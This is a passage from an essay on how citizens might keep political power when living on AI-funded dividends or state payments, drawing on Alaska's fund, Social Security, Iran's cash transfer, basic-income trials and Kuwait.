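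Keithley wants the amendment to give residents half of what the state takes from the fund each year. By his figures, this would be about $975 million a year, or 29%, less than the old formula requires. That implies a dividend costing about $2.4 billion a year, four times the cost of the $1,000 payment in 2026. The state has no income or sales tax, so it could hardly cover the difference without taxing residents or making very deep cuts. A constitutional dividend of that size could therefore force Alaska to complete Hammond's plan after half a century.

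In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving them $962.5 million and 44 million acres, mostly through new regional and village corporations. Each eligible person alive at the time received shares in these corporations. Shareholders elect the directors, can sue them, and receive whatever dividends the corporation pays. A governor cannot cut those dividends with a veto, and if the state took the shares, the US Constitution would require it to pay for them.

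Owning shares also has drawbacks. Several Alaska Native corporations came close to bankruptcy in the 1980s, and people born after 1971 did not get shares unless they inherited them or existing shareholders voted to include them. Congress restricted sales of the shares because it feared that outsiders would soon buy the corporations. Something similar happened in Russia after the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on sales prevents this, but it also keeps owners from selling their shares to pay for something like a house.

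### Public shares in AI companies

Some American proposals would give the public part ownership of AI companies instead of money from them. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Bernie Sanders's plan would do this in one step, through a public fund holding half the shares of three AI companies. A company can hand over shares even if it has no profits to tax, and the public gains if the shares later rise in value.

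Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) ask for much less in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*. Companies that received major research grants, public computing or government contracts would give between 1% and 5% of their equity to a public fund. The fund would pay a dividend to all citizens and support displaced workers, education and public services. As in Alaska, someone would have to decide each year how to divide the money between the dividend and the other uses.

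A small stake would not pay people much. A 3% share of a company worth $1 trillion is worth $30 billion. If a fund spent 4% of that each year, close to what Alaska's fund pays out, it could give roughly $3.50 to each of about 340 million Americans. At that rate, paying everyone $1,000 a year would take a fund of $8.5 trillion.

Public ownership also gives a government a new reason to protect the companies it should be regulating. If it owned half of an AI company, a safety rule that halved the company's profits would also halve the government's income from its shares. Norway avoids much of this conflict because its fund invests only abroad, and Alaska's fund has invested very little in Alaska. A country could sell its AI shares and invest broadly, as these funds do, but it would then lose most of its stake in AI's growth.

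Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) make the strongest economic case for spreading ownership, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect that when AI can do all the essential work, physical capital such as chips and robots will be the scarce resource, and its owners will receive nearly all income. That ownership is very unequal today. They cite US inequality figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

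They conclude that two policies could lastingly reduce inequality. One is a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. The other is Universal Basic Capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets. The United States has already taken a small step toward Universal Basic Capital. A 2025 law puts $1,000 into an investment account owned by each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% a year, the money would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

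For inequality, it may matter little whether citizens own the capital or the state owns it and pays them. Suppose each person's equal share of the country's AI capital earns $20,000 a year and public services cost $4,000 a person. Each person ends up with $16,000 whether the state owns the capital, keeps $4,000 per person and pays out the rest, or citizens own it and each pay $4,000 in tax.

| Who owns the AI capital | How the government gets its $4,000 | How it can reduce what people receive |
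|---|---|---|
| The state, which sets the payment each year | Keeps it | Vote for a smaller payment |
| The state, with a payment fixed in the constitution | Keeps it | Amend the constitution |
| Citizens, through their own shares | Taxes the returns | Raise the tax, or take the shares and pay for them |

If Alaska's politicians cannot agree on a dividend, residents get none, because the legislature has to vote for it. If citizens owned the shares, their income would continue without a vote, and the government would get nothing until it passed a tax. Households that owned shares would also be harder to threaten than households waiting for a payment. Kulveit and colleagues see the risk of such threats as a danger of state-funded income.

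The government would still not need healthy or educated citizens, because AI would earn the returns regardless of citizens' condition. Citizens also could not easily refuse to pay, because a company could deduct the tax before paying them. Their power over the government would have to come through their representatives. Most taxes continue until a legislature repeals them, so citizens would have something like the English Parliament's power over the king only if the tax on their shares expired regularly and the government had to ask for it again.

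## Pensioners, cash grants and the vote

If citizens lived on money from the state, they would have to protect that income mainly by voting. Many people already get most of their income this way, but the political influence of such groups has varied widely, from English paupers, who could not vote, to American pensioners, who can stop a president from cutting their benefits.

### How a pension made older Americans powerful

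Social Security, the American public pension, began paying monthly benefits in 1940. In the 1950s the benefits were still small, many old people received none, and the elderly participated less in politics than younger adults. By the end of the century they voted and donated to campaigns more than any other age group.

In the 2003 book *How Policies Make Citizens*, the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that the pension caused part of this change. The opening chapter, *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, explains that the pension gave older people an income and the free time of retirement, and tied their living standards to decisions in Washington. People who otherwise had little in common shared an interest that parties and campaign groups could appeal to. When politicians threatened the pension, older people took part in politics even more, and the pension survived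 and kept them active.

The best evidence for this is that poorer pensioners do more to defend the pension than richer ones, even though richer people are more active in most kinds of politics. Poorer pensioners also depend on it more. In 1992 the poorest 40% of older Americans got over 80% of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18%. In *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, Campbell (2002) used a 1990 survey and found that the poorer pensioners were, the more likely they were to have complained to an official about Social Security payments in the previous five years. Older people also seem to vote more because of better health and education, but that would not explain why the poorest complained the most.

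The survey included only 235 people aged 65 or over. Even at the lowest incomes, the estimated share who had complained was at most about 6%, so the pattern depends on few complaints. The results for voting and donations are less clear. Pensioners with middle incomes were the most likely to say that Social Security had influenced their vote or led them to donate, and the richest were less likely to say so.

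Poor pensioners also had help that other poor Americans lacked. During the 1996 campaign, the parties contacted poor pensioners as often as rich ones, whereas among younger people they concentrated on the better-off. Half of all older Americans belonged to AARP, an organisation that lobbies for them. Many poorer pensioners went to senior centres, where they heard about politics.

Politicians learned to be careful about cutting pensions. In May 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration proposed a sharp cut in pensions for people who retired at 62. About a week later the Senate, which Reagan's party controlled, voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against it. Congress did cut benefits in 1983, when Social Security was close to running out of money. It delayed one increase for existing pensioners by six months and taxed the benefits of richer ones, but it raised the retirement age only for people who were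 then about 45 or younger.

### What pensioners had that others may lack

American workers pay for Social Security through a payroll tax, so pensioners feel they have earned their benefits. Franklin Roosevelt, who created the programme, wanted this. "With those taxes in there," he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." Campbell thinks these contributions spare pensioners the stigma that stops many people on welfare from demanding more.

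The contributions give pensioners a strong moral claim to their benefits but a weak legal one, so pensions are safe mainly because politicians are afraid to cut them. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him for having once been a communist and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 1960 that stopping it was lawful, because workers do not own their future benefits as property.

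People who had never held a job could not say that they had paid for their grants. This might make them slightly less willing to defend the grants, since Americans in Sjursen's game punished leaders somewhat more readily for keeping money that citizens had earned. But contributions are not essential, because Alaskans fiercely defended their dividend without having paid for it.

Pensioners also have allies who are still at work. Most workers expect to draw a pension themselves, and many would have to support their parents if the state did not. Social Security's funding also protects it. Campbell (2012) describes Paul Pierson's argument that the programme is hard to replace with private savings accounts because today's payroll taxes pay today's pensioners. Workers who switched would have to pay twice, for their own retirement and for the people who have already retired.

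A population without wages would have neither protection. Nobody would be paying in now to receive money later, and no large group of workers would stand between the recipients and the government. But recipients would have plenty of free time and an obvious shared interest, and if everyone received the payment, they would have little reason to be ashamed of it.

Social Security also rises automatically with prices, under a law that Congress passed in 1972, so pensioners keep their purchasing power even if politicians do nothing. Cash welfare for poor families has no such protection. In 1996 Congress replaced the main programme with a grant to the states of about $16.5 billion a year. It has never raised the grant to match inflation, so the grant has lost about half of its value without anyone having to vote for a cut.

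### Losing the vote by taking relief

In England, the Reform Act of 1832 barred men in towns from voting if they had received poor relief in the past year. Parliament later extended the rule to the counties, and it lasted until the reform of 1918. In 1934, during the Depression, the constitutions of 14 US states still denied the vote to people on relief.

Supporters of these rules thought that a dependent person could not vote freely. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that property qualifications were meant to exclude people who had "no will of their own" and would vote as someone else told them. He wanted to keep such people from influencing the government. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about people who depend on a state-funded income, but they fear what the government could do to the recipients.

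Another argument, which John Stuart Mill made in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), was that people who pay no tax have every reason to vote for lavish spending, because the money is not theirs. Mill would have denied the vote to anyone on poor relief, but he wanted almost everyone else to have it. Workers already paid taxes on goods such as tea and sugar, but Mill thought they hardly noticed. He therefore suggested a small direct tax on every adult, so that all voters would feel they were spending their own money.

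Britain's first state pension shows that people could receive public money without losing their rights. From January 1909 the government paid up to five shillings a week to poor people aged 70 or over. They had paid no contributions, and the money came from general taxation, so their financial position was much like that of people on poor relief. But the law stated that no one would lose the vote for receiving a pension. Parliament had decided that old people were entitled to this money, while poor relief was still seen as a sign of failure.

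Americans on welfare can vote today, but they vote and campaign even less than other people with similar incomes and education. Campbell's 2003 book attributes this partly to how welfare offices treat them. Caseworkers ask intrusive questions and seem free to grant or refuse benefits, so recipients conclude that speaking up is pointless. Sarah Bruch, a sociologist, likewise told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that dealing with a government programme affects how people see themselves as citizens. People who find welfare offices hard to deal with may also have other problems that keep them out of politics, so comparing recipients with other people cannot settle whether this treatment reduces participation.

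### Iran's shrinking payment

Iran's monthly cash payment, which made up for sharp rises in fuel and bread prices, was worth about $45 a person when it began in December 2010. For an average household, this came to two thirds of the minimum wage.

The government had first planned to exclude the richest 30%. According to Karshenas and Tabatabai (2019), in *Universal Basic Income by Default*, so many households objected to how officials had classified them that the government paid everyone the same. It also put the first payments into people's bank accounts weeks in advance and unlocked them on the day prices rose, so that nobody had to trust a promise of future payment. There was little unrest. Salehi-Isfahani (2014), in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment*, calculates that the share of Iranians living on less than about $5 a day fell from 10.2% in 2009 to 5.1% in 2012.

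But the payments cost about a third more than the higher prices brought in, and the government printed money to cover the difference. International sanctions then cut Iran's oil exports by half and its currency collapsed. A fixed payment loses value every year that prices rise. If inflation is *π* a year, then after *n* years it buys only

1 / (1 + *π*)^*n*

of what it bought at first. At 15% inflation it loses half its value in five years, and at 40% it loses more than four fifths. The Economic Research Forum, a network of Middle Eastern economists, reports that Iran's payment lost half its value in its first five years. By 2019, Karshenas and Tabatabai write, inflation had wiped out most of it.

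Iranians did resist, but mostly when the government tried to take something away openly. Protests by truck drivers kept the diesel price to nine times its old level, instead of the planned 22 times. Parliament then refused to raise energy prices further, and in real terms they fell by more than 60% in three years. In April 2016 it passed a law that implied ending payments to some 24 million people. President Hassan Rouhani, who faced an election the following year, removed only about 5 million, and 1.5 million of them got their payments back after complaining. In 2018, after unrest in about a hundred cities, the government dropped a plan to exclude millions more.

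Recipients could thus protect their place on the list, even in a country where unelected clerics decide who may run for president. But they could not stop inflation from reducing the value of everyone's payment a little each month, and no official had to announce a cut that people could protest against.

Cash did not always prevent unrest either. In November 2019 Iran's government raised petrol prices by at least 50% overnight and promised the proceeds to about 60 million people. Protests still spread across the country, and security forces killed more than 300 people, by Amnesty International's count.

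### Does cash make people vote?

American pensioners and Iranian families differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of a payment. A recent American trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a lottery to decide who got the larger of two payments. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, and another 2,000 people received $50 a month.

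*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cash grants did not make people more likely to vote or otherwise take part in politics. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of extra income as large as that gap suggests. Recipients' trust in government and support for democracy did not change either. There was some evidence that they came to see work as more important, including as a condition for government help.

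OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients also came to like their state governor slightly more, although the governor had nothing to do with the money. The researchers think people in a better mood may view whoever is in charge more favorably.

These recipients had no need to vote to protect their payments, which came from a non-profit and which no politician could cut. Most of them also kept working. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments reduced the share of people working or looking for work by only 4.1 percentage points. The trial therefore provides good evidence about the effects of extra money, but little about the effects of depending on the state for a living.

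In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their unemployment benefit. Recipients no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, estimate that this raised turnout in the 2017 local elections by about 3 percentage points, from 36%. Among people who vote only sometimes, turnout rose by 6 to 8 points, and the effect lasted into the national election held after the payments ended.

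More money does not seem to explain the Finnish result, because only recipients who found a job gained financially, and their turnout did not rise. In surveys, recipients reported trusting politicians more and feeling more able to influence politics, perhaps because the state had stopped supervising them so closely. The average effect is promising but not firmly established, because electronic voting records covered only 655 of the recipients in 2017, and turnout in a group of that size can easily vary by 2 points by chance.

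Cash payments may raise voting more among recipients' children than among the recipients themselves. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino and began sharing part of the profits equally among its adult members. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) compared Cherokee families with neighbours who received nothing. The payments, about $4,700 a year, did not change how often parents voted, but children from poorer homes were 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), reaches the same conclusions.

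| Payment | Who paid it | Did recipients have more money? | Effect on voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trial | A non-profit | Yes | None found |
| Finnish basic income | The state | Only if they found work | Up about 3 points |
| Cherokee casino profits | The tribe | Yes | None for parents, up 8–20 points for children from poorer homes |

Akee and colleagues suspect that the Cherokee children voted more partly because more of them finished school on time. If so, a basic income would have the same benefit only where the government also kept running good schools, which Drago and Laine fear it would stop doing.

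### Gratitude and power

Politicians who hand out money often gain votes. From 2005 to 2007 Uruguay's new left-wing government paid poor families a monthly grant. It decided who qualified with a score based on their circumstances, so families just above and just below the cut-off were very similar. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, found that those who received the grant were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer that government to the previous one, even after the payments stopped. (Their 2009 draft, *Government transfers and political support*, had put the effect at 21 to 28 points.)

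Manacorda and colleagues think voters were using the grant as information rather than showing gratitude. People who know little about politics can reasonably guess that a government that helps them once will help them again.

In either case, recipients who support the politician who pays them don't necessarily have power over the government. They have power if politicians who would rather not pay them do so anyway. A ruler can win gratitude with a payment and still be free to stop it, as Saudi Arabia's king is with the cash support he extends by decree.

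When parties compete, voters' gratitude for cash grants can give them power, as it has in Brazil. The political scientist Cesar Zucco found in 2013 that recipients of Brazil's grants for poor families tended to favour the governing party's presidential candidate in 2002, 2006 and 2010, even though a different party took office after the 2002 election. Both parties therefore had a reason to keep the grants. In August 2022, two months before an election, President Jair Bolsonaro, a right-winger who had once attacked the programme, raised the payment from 400 to 600 reais a month. His opponent, Lula da Silva, promised to keep it at 600. Recipients did not have to vote for Bolsonaro to get the increase, and polls found that most preferred Lula, who won.

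Recipients in the United States also took the money and voted as they liked. In the 1930s Roosevelt's government helped the states pay pensions to poor old people. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that the policy raised turnout among elderly Republicans and lost Roosevelt votes in counties that leaned Republican.

People who live on a payment may also use their influence to protect its source. Crepelle, Mahdavi and Parker (2022), in *Effects of per capita payments on governance*, studied when Native American tribes closed their casinos during the Covid pandemic, which killed Native Americans at a higher rate than other groups. Casinos stayed open 17% to 29% longer if the tribe paid part of the profits directly to its members. The researchers controlled for casino size, income and population, but tribes that pay their members may differ in other ways.

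The Ho-Chunk Nation in Wisconsin closed its six casinos in March 2020, and the loss of revenue forced it to stop its payments to members. It began to reopen the casinos two months later. A dividend from AI companies could likewise give voters, as well as the government, a reason to oppose safety rules that cut the companies' profits.

### Who counts as a taxpayer

In *Read My Lips* (2017), the political scientist Vanessa Williamson reports on interviews with Americans about their taxes. Many were proud to pay and saw it as proof that they were responsible members of the community. They called themselves taxpayers to say that the government ought to listen to them.

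Pride in paying can also make people look down on those they think do not pay. Many of Williamson's interviewees thought mainly of income tax when they talked about taxpayers. They overlooked the sales and payroll taxes that poor people pay, so they overestimated how many people paid nothing. In 2012 the presidential candidate Mitt Romney told donors that 47% of Americans paid no income tax, depended on the government and would never vote for him. Most of those households did pay payroll tax, and many of the others were pensioners.

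This is a problem for the plan to pay everyone an income and tax their spending. Every household would pay VAT, but if people overlook sales taxes now, they may not think of themselves as taxpayers then. The owners of AI companies, who would pay the largest visible sums, could claim the respect given to taxpayers. Mill's small direct tax might help a little, since everyone could then say they had paid. But tying political standing to a tax can exclude people. Many Southern US states required voters to pay a poll tax and used it to keep Black people and poor whites from voting.

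### When recipients are the majority

Voters who live on transfers today are usually a minority, and in an automated economy they might be nearly everyone. That could make them much stronger in elections. A government loses votes by cutting a payment if

*r* × *d* > (1 − *r*) × *g*,

where *r* is the share of voters who receive it, *d* is the share of recipients who turn against the government because of the cut, and *g* is the share of other voters whom the savings win over. Suppose that *d* is 20% and *g* is 3%.

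| Payment | Voters who receive it | Votes lost, per 100 voters | Votes gained, per 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for the poor | 5% | 1 | 2.9 |
| Pension | 25% | 5 | 2.3 |
| Income for almost everyone | 95% | 19 | 0.2 |

In this example, a government wins votes by cutting help for the poor but would lose power if it cut almost everyone's income. It could still try to divide the recipients. If it dropped 30 voters out of every 100 and gave part of the savings to the other 70, it would lose 6 votes, but it would gain votes overall if more than about 9% of the 70 rewarded it with theirs. Iran's parliament tried to drop about the same proportion of people. A law requiring equal payments to everyone makes it harder to divide recipients this way.

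The calculation assumes that the government will hold a fair election and leave if it loses. The payments described here can't show whether it would do so if people had only their votes, because workers in the United States, Finland, Uruguay and Brazil still paid most of their countries' taxes and could halt the economy if a government cancelled an election. That protected pensioners and the poor too, without their having to provide the protection themselves. Even in Iran, where the state got much of its money from oil, strikes had helped bring down the Shah in 1979.

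Kuwait comes closer to having an electorate that lives on the state. Oil supplies about nine tenths of the government's revenue, most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government, and foreigners do most of the other work. Kuwaitis used their elected parliament to demand higher pay and more generous benefits, and for years parliament refused to pass a law allowing the government to borrow. The emir, whom voters could not remove, then suspended parliament, and ten months later, in 2025, the government issued the law by decree.
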